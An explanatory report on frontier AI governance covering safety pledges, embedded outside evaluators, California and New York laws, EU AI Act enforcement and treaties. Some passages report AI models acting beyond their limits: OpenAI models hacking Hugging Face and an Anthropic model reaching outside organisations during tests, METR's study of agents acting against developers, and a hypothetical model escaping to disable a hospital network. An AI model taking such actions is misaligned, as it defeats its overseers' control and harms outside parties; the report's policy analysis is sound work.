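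The Gemini case shows how limited the testing promise is. Google DeepMind is based in London, yet the British institute received one of the company's most important models only after the public did. British ministers had considered making cooperation compulsory. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to align with the Trump administration, according to TIME.

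The summits have no permanent secretariat to monitor commitments. After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments and report on their progress. This would fill the gap, but the organisation includes some of the companies whose promises it would be tracking, and it cannot make ministers answer its questions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

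Most of these studies rely on what companies choose to publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their offices or systems, which could let them check promises that the public cannot.

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March to examine the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't judge for themselves whether a missing passage matters.

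Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

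Evaluators with this kind of access could settle some of the questions the scoring studies leave open. They could check how well a company protects its model weights without revealing its security measures to potential thieves. They could also check whether the company ran the tests in its framework, and whether managers followed the framework's rules when the results were bad.

The redaction rights are reasonable for trade secrets and weapons-related findings, but "confidential information" could cover most of what happens inside an AI company. Delays could matter just as much. If OpenAI asked for and was granted a month's delay, the evaluators' findings on a new model might appear only after its release, as Google's detailed results did.

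Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs the company's consent to continue. METR also introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. Neither company's arrangement affects the eight Seoul signatories that still have no framework for an evaluator to check.

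## How do voluntary pledges become law?

In January 2026, California made the Seoul promise to publish and follow a frontier safety framework a legal duty for the largest developers, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers can use such a framework to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Lawmakers mostly adopted the parts of the promise that leading companies were already keeping. Only the EU's code of practice includes the hardest part, stopping work on a model that is too dangerous.

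### One promise in four texts

The California Legislature's *SB 53* is closest to the Seoul text. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outside evaluators. The main change is the requirement to comply. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, whereas the Seoul signatories only promised to report on how they implement theirs.

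The developer still chooses its thresholds. In the invented example, California could punish a developer for ignoring its own threshold of 60 correct answers, but not for choosing 60 instead of 40. A developer also has no general duty to stop, though it must keep any promise to halt that its framework contains.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding version of such pledges, written for the EU. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry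 practice.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed its own law. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban. They also replaced much of the bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

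New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California's law. It also let its financial regulator write further rules, so officials can tighten the details without a new act.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
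| Coverage | The 20 companies that signed | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same as California |
| Framework deadline | February 2025 | Before the model's release | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
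| Duty to stop | In the extreme case, which the company judges | For signatories, if they judge the risks unacceptable | Only if the developer's framework includes one | Only if the developer's framework includes one |
| Maximum penalty | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

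A developer with a yearly turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion in penalties in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The American laws probably work mainly through publicity and the fear of repeated violations.

### Which gaps did the laws close?

Several excuses that companies used under the pledges would now be harder to defend. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Google, which justified its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, would struggle to do so under this rule. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but that would not be enough to settle the question under SB 53, because the answer depends on how much computing power the developer used in training.

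California still lets companies weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks may even encourage vaguer ones, because a developer with strict rules takes on more legal risk than a competitor with loose ones. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. There are good reasons to separate the two, but a company's most ambitious promises may then be in the document that the state can't enforce.

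### How a voluntary code can have legal force

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding but general, so the code of practice fills in the details, such as what a risk assessment should contain.

Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that do can use it to demonstrate compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other means, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses has the same duties and must convince the Commission that it meets them another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both. At Seoul, by contrast, a company that declined to sign took on no duty.

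The AI Office can still investigate whether companies that sign the code do what it describes, although the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called the code a "clear, collaborative route to compliance" in remarks that ASIS International quoted.

The duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers of these older models therefore got three years between the Seoul summit and the first possible fine.

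### Enforcement since August 2026

The first test of the AI Office's powers came from that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer.

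Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not formally accused either company of breaking the law by 6 December, and it may decide not to.

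The biggest legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules, like the Seoul commitments, are weak on risks during development. California's law is clearer because it also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments.

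### Contracts, standards and false promises

A government can also make a pledge enforceable by writing it into procurement contracts. Procurement officers can refuse to contract with a developer unless it has a published framework and an outside auditor. President Trump used this method for a different purpose in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to write requirements for political neutrality into their contracts for language models. Procurement needs no new statute, but a developer can avoid the condition by turning down the contract, and a government that depends on one supplier may not want to insist on the condition.

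Technical standards take longer to write but reach more companies. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard, written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The code of practice gives no such presumption and is meant to serve until standards exist. In California, frameworks must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards. If a standards body adopted the methods in the government institutes' guide for evaluators, the guide could influence the law without any legislature voting on it. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so these standards have some influence even in countries that were not at the summits.

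A false promise can be illegal even if it was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. In 1998 it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misleading users about what it did with their personal data, although no general federal law required a website to have a privacy policy. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises safety tests it never ran.

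Investors can rely on similar rules if a company's statements affect its share price. The American securities regulator sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, partly over a description of its security practices on its website. A judge dismissed most of the case the next year but let the fraud claim about that description proceed. The regulator dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the company had committed fraud. The ruling still suggests that statements on a company's safety page could support a fraud claim.

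These cases depend heavily on wording. Courts tend to treat "we take safety seriously" as a boast that nobody should rely on, whereas a claim that a named institute tested a model before release is either true or false. Many summit promises are closer to the boast, and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" would help a defendant. A company that honestly changes its policy has usually deceived nobody, so such cases could not have stopped developers from weakening their promises to pause.

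Consumer law could weaken state AI rules as well as enforce company promises. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 warning that companies which design chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could be deceiving consumers. The FTC also suggested that complying with Colorado's anti-discrimination law might expose companies to federal liability.

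### Where Congress has stopped

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June 2026 that would have gone well beyond California's version of the Seoul promise. The largest developers would have had to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Safety, labour and other civil society groups criticised that exchange.

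By September, senators were discussing still stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would have let the federal government block a model and would have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

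On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and nobody knows whether a majority supported it.

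The next Congress begins in January 2027 with a Democratic majority in the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that the administration, which prefers light regulation, could still veto any bill.

### The attempts to override state laws

With no federal law, only state laws make frontier frameworks compulsory in the United States, and Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers made another attempt that November.

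Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the authority it claims. No court had settled the dispute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

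A lawsuit can lead a state to weaken a law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any judge had decided the case, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices. California and New York have not retreated in this way, but Governor Hochul had already brought New York's act closer to California's.

Congress could legally override state AI laws, which the president can't do. Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its exceptions protect state procurement, so a state could still demand an audited framework from the companies it buys from. Trahan published a different plan on 19 November, under which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive.

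### Do pledges prepare the ground for law or delay it?

California provides the best evidence that voluntary pledges help laws pass. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill than the later SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 left out the "kill switch" and outside audits included in earlier proposals. SB 53 instead required the kind of document that several developers already published. The legislature's findings in the act cite this practice but note that not every company reported adequately. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California State Assembly recorded support from Anthropic and opposition from several industry groups.

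The pledge gave lawmakers a tested model and made it hard for companies to claim that compliance was impossible. It may also have limited lawmakers' ambition. The requirements that failed in California were mostly ones that companies had not already accepted, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous deployments to match California.

The EU's experience is weaker evidence than it seems that voluntary pledges become law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its duties for powerful models in December 2023, five months before companies made their pledges at the Seoul summit. The pledges probably helped the experts who wrote the Act's code of practice, since they could draw on companies' existing frameworks, but the EU would have had binding duties without the pledges.

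Critics who think pledges delay law can point to Britain, which hosted the first summit but still has no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. When Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). But the government also waited because it wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, so the pledges may have been more an excuse for the delay than its cause.

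The companies signed the White House accord on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, which makes the accord look even more suspicious, but the timing doesn't show that one led to the other. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning, before the signing, that the wider negotiations were already stuck. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in urging senators to let the government, not companies, set the standards. The groups described recent voluntary commitments as a step forward that would reach only as far as the companies allowed.

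Many of the same companies signed pledges in Washington, Seoul and New Delhi, yet California legislated and Congress did not. This makes it unlikely that pledges reliably cause or prevent laws. They seem to have more influence on what a law contains once a legislature wants one. The more serious danger is that Congress overrides the state laws and leaves only voluntary pledges in the country where most of the leading developers are based.

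Once its signatories hire their outside auditors, the accord will provide a better test of whether pledges help or delay legislation. Audits were among the requirements that California's lawmakers gave up. If pledges help, a bill that requires audits should be easier to pass in 2027, when companies can no longer argue that nobody knows how to do one. If pledges delay legislation, the bill's opponents will cite the audit contracts as proof that it isn't needed.

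## Who takes part, and who is left out?

The most detailed promises on frontier AI have come from small meetings between AI companies and a few mostly wealthy governments. Trade unions, campaign groups and most developing countries have had little part in those meetings. Developing countries and campaign groups had a much larger role in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but its participants negotiated no commitments.

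### Attendance in figures

| Forum | Countries | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, including the host | 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society groups, 7 international organisations |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | 18 companies and industry bodies, 9 academic and civil society groups, 3 international organisations |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 100 | Hundreds of organisations over a week of events |
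| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 endorsed the declaration | The EU and a UN fund also endorsed it |
| UN dialogue, 2026 | 163 | More than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other bodies |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The Paris total counts every country that any participant came from, while the New Delhi total counts endorsements. The UK government's participant list for Seoul leaves out at least eight of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement there. All 193 UN members could attend the 2026 dialogue, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

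At Bletchley, academic and civil society groups outnumbered companies, but some of these groups had close ties to the industry. The UK government counted Cohere's research lab among them, along with the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments as a developer six months later. It also counted the Brookings Institution, a think tank that now lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors and says that donations do not influence its findings. The list included no trade unions. Half of the 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

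### Small meetings and large ones

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, wanted only about 100 people there because the venue was small and the meeting was meant to be tightly focused. A smaller session between government leaders and ten companies then produced the testing plan. Details are easier to settle when few participants have to agree and each controls something the plan needs, such as a model or a testing institute.

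The UN dialogue, by contrast, ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write on their own authority. The UN says it chose this format deliberately so that every country can take part equally. The 2026 summary listed four areas of "emerging convergence", including that AI holds promise if governments weigh the opportunities against the risks, and that no single government or company can govern it alone. Hardly any government would object to either statement, and neither specifies what developers should do. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at a private discussion later that month found the dialogue abstract, while others saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

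A group's size does not explain everything, since the plan for common risk thresholds came from 27 countries and the EU. The UN dialogue will also attempt something harder at its second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires that session's co-chairs to consult governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

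A large forum can also lack serious participation from a country it needs. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, but Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the country as absent, or at best peripheral, even though most leading developers have their headquarters there.

### The open letter before Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, coordinated it with two digital rights groups, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. Ekklesia reports that the signatories included the American federation AFL-CIO and international union bodies that together represent tens of millions of workers.

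The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. In the text quoted by UNI Global Union, they objected to a "closed-door event" focused on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The complaints about the guest list and the agenda were connected, because union officials would probably have asked about jobs and working conditions.

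Some of the groups that did attend raised similar worries in a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, arguing that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They wanted research for policymakers to be independent of industry, and they wanted regulators and researchers to decide what access outside evaluators get. They stressed that they were only a small subset of the groups working on AI and could not speak for the rest.

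The Paris summit later made the future of work one of its themes, but its statement contained no firm promises to workers.

### China's place at Bletchley

Sunak's decision to invite China drew criticism from within his own party. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). During the summit, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so "it might not be appropriate for China to join" them, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*.

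Britain did not list China among the participants in the senior meeting on the second day, and no Chinese official appeared in the group photograph. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said the next day that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended. China did not back the testing plan agreed on the second day, so the plan did not cover Chinese models. The ministry declined to explain why China had not backed it.

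Not everyone invited to the summits has signed up to their agreements. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list for Bletchley, and Tencent was also on the list for Seoul, but neither has signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese government was on the Seoul list too, but endorsed neither of the texts agreed there.

### States with no frontier developer

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. A government with no frontier developer in its territory can still regulate what companies sell there, but a developer may leave if the market is small.

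ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) argues that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say. The summit lists support this. The Bletchley list included three governments from Africa and one from Latin America. The Seoul list included only Rwanda from Africa and none from Latin America, although Mexico endorsed the ministers' statement.

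#### What the UN consultation found

The UN received 1,532 written submissions before the 2026 dialogue. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. One likely reason is that most governments have no frontier developer in their country and worry about being left behind.

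The result is less clear-cut than it sounds. The questionnaire that the OECD (2026) completed asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for urgent action and for their own involvement. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and "first" presumably means the theme that most members of a group chose. The OECD said its choices reflected what it could contribute. A ministry might likewise have chosen capacity-building because it runs training programmes, not because it thinks dangerous models matter less.

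"Safety" also means different things to different people. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that at a meeting in India in February 2026, many participants from the Global South used the word mainly for harms that are already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. The consultation result does not show that civil society groups share frontier developers' view of which risks matter most.

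A government does not necessarily speak for everyone in its country. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable, which they think distracts from the question of who profits from AI. A minister who asks for more computing power may have different interests from a citizen whom an automated system has wrongly refused welfare.

Campaign groups also found that joining the dialogue did not guarantee them much influence. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, a fair share of speaking slots and two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

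### Do companies write their own rules?

Critics of these forums accuse the companies of capture, which means gaining enough influence to shape rules in their own interest. The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest example, because Meta's chief executive circulated the draft and later signed the final version. The White House also showed its draft testing framework to AI companies but not to the public.

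Companies can also influence the rules before drafting begins. Speakers at the meeting in India argued that a few frontier developers dominate the discussion of which risks are acceptable and how to deal with them, and that the societies that bear the consequences therefore have little say. The Seoul commitments formally give companies much of this power, because each developer sets its own risk thresholds.

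This evidence shows that companies had influence, but not how much stricter the rules would have been without that influence. California is a rough comparison because its lawmakers mostly dropped the requirements that companies had not already accepted. But several industry groups opposed even the weaker law, and the EU adopted stricter rules, so companies do not always get what they want.

The industry replies that rules written without companies would be uninformed. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in its submission to the UN that industry should take part "on equal footing with governments", so that people with experience developing and deploying AI could inform the discussions. Critics accept part of this argument. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), signed by campaigners, called governments and industry "indispensable participants".

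Forums need companies' knowledge, but that does not justify giving companies an equal say. A legislature can question a company's engineers and then vote without them. A better argument for an equal say is that companies would ignore rules they had not agreed to. This is true of a voluntary forum, where a company can refuse to sign, but much less true of law, which applies whether or not the company agrees.

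### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, created a permanent forum for company executives and heads of state, the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chair the commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July. Benioff told Axios that the group would unite "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026).

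The list of 44 founding members published by IT Edge News breaks down like this:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and a trade body | 28 |
| International and regional organisations | 6 |
| Government ministers | 5 |
| Heads of state | 3 |
| Other non-profit bodies | 2 |

Six of the companies have signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The eight governments are Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo, and no Seoul signatory has its home in any of these countries. Membership gives these governments regular contact with companies they could not otherwise summon. The American and Chinese governments, which have the most legal power over those companies, are not members.

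The AI for Good Global Commission can't make binding rules. According to its *About Us*, it meets once a year and issues "calls to action" on trust in AI, access to it and its use against global problems. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that members called for urgent action on all three at the first meeting. Axios thought the Commission might have the most success bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people still offline.

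Some of its other subjects are more sensitive. Its work on trust will consider how much intervention is needed to ensure responsible AI development. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* also covers how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a large commercial interest in how these questions are answered.

The Commission's web page once listed civil society among the groups it would bring together, but it now mentions only government, business and international institutions. More than 30 organisations signed the letter to the ITU that July, objecting to the "apparent absence" of meaningful civil society and academic representation. They asked for independent members from both groups and for an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN dialogue. The web page now says that new members will join and broaden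 the Commission's perspectives.

### Rules on disclosure and balance

The strictest membership rules apply to the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members advise governments but do not negotiate. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and selection must take account of geographical and gender balance. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

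The UN dialogue also pairs its co-chairs in this way, and it publishes the names of donors who help people from developing countries attend. The 2026 donors were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry, with no AI companies among them. The resolution that set up the dialogue has no conflict-of-interest rule for speakers.

Each summit's host decides whom to invite. Britain published the names of the organisations at Bletchley and Seoul, but the lists do not show who funds those organisations. The AI for Good Global Commission's published descriptions of its work contain no rule on disclosure, conflicts of interest or the balance between companies and other members. The Commission could adopt the scientific panel's disclosure rule without waiting for governments to negotiate.

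Disclosure would not settle every dispute about independence. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution requires experts to declare such conflicts but does not specify who decides whether a conflict disqualifies an expert.

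## What treaties and other agreements between states on AI exist or are proposed?

No treaty in force limits what frontier AI developers may build. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs more ratifications before it enters into force, and the treaty that 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 sets up an organisation. Most other agreements between states are political commitments and not legally binding.

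| Agreement | Participants | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed, and only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not in force |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 37 states, including China | Treaty founding an organisation |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026–27 | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion |
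| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | The United States and China | Political agreement |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states. They negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

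The text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), places duties on states, which then decide what laws or other measures they need. If a welfare office uses an AI system to refuse someone's claim, and the system significantly affects human rights, the state must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Each party must also have measures to assess and reduce AI risks throughout a system's life, including testing before first use "where appropriate". It must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it doesn't have to impose one.

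#### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

In their declarations, Norway and the EU both chose direct application, and the EU said it would do this through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. A state can change its declaration at any time.

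This choice matters for frontier AI because private companies build most of the leading models. A state that chooses other measures still has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. But it could argue that voluntary commitments are an appropriate measure, and the convention has no court to decide whether they are. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

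The argument for this choice is that it kept more countries in the negotiations. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. A single strict rule for companies might have produced a better text but fewer signatures, much as France's wording did at the Paris summit.

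#### What the convention leaves out

The convention doesn't cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could therefore exempt its use of a frontier model for intelligence work from the convention's procedures.

The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore probably cover a test in which a model escaped and disabled a hospital network. It probably would not cover training a dangerous model inside a secure laboratory, even though companies are meant to consider risks at that stage under the Seoul commitments.

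#### Who checks compliance

Every party must set up or name at least one independent body to oversee compliance at home. Each party must also report on its measures to a Conference of the Parties, made up of all the states that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but it can't fine a state or inspect a company.

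Each party's reports must also cover its policy on companies. The summits have no such reporting duty. A party can leave, but it stays bound for at least three months after giving notice.

#### When it will enter into force

The convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 but isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

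The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), recorded no other ratification as of October 2026. It lists 20 signatory states, 15 of them Council of Europe members. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June.

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

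The United States, which has the most frontier developers, signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China, its main rival, has not signed. Because China took no part in the negotiations, it can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. Those governments have mostly sided with Washington on AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

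China proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

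According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention, so governments don't necessarily see the two as rivals.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's official account of the agreement, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry mentions no specific duties for members, such as testing models, reporting incidents or restricting a developer. An agreement of this kind usually obliges members to take part in the organisation's governing bodies and help fund it, rather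 than to regulate AI.

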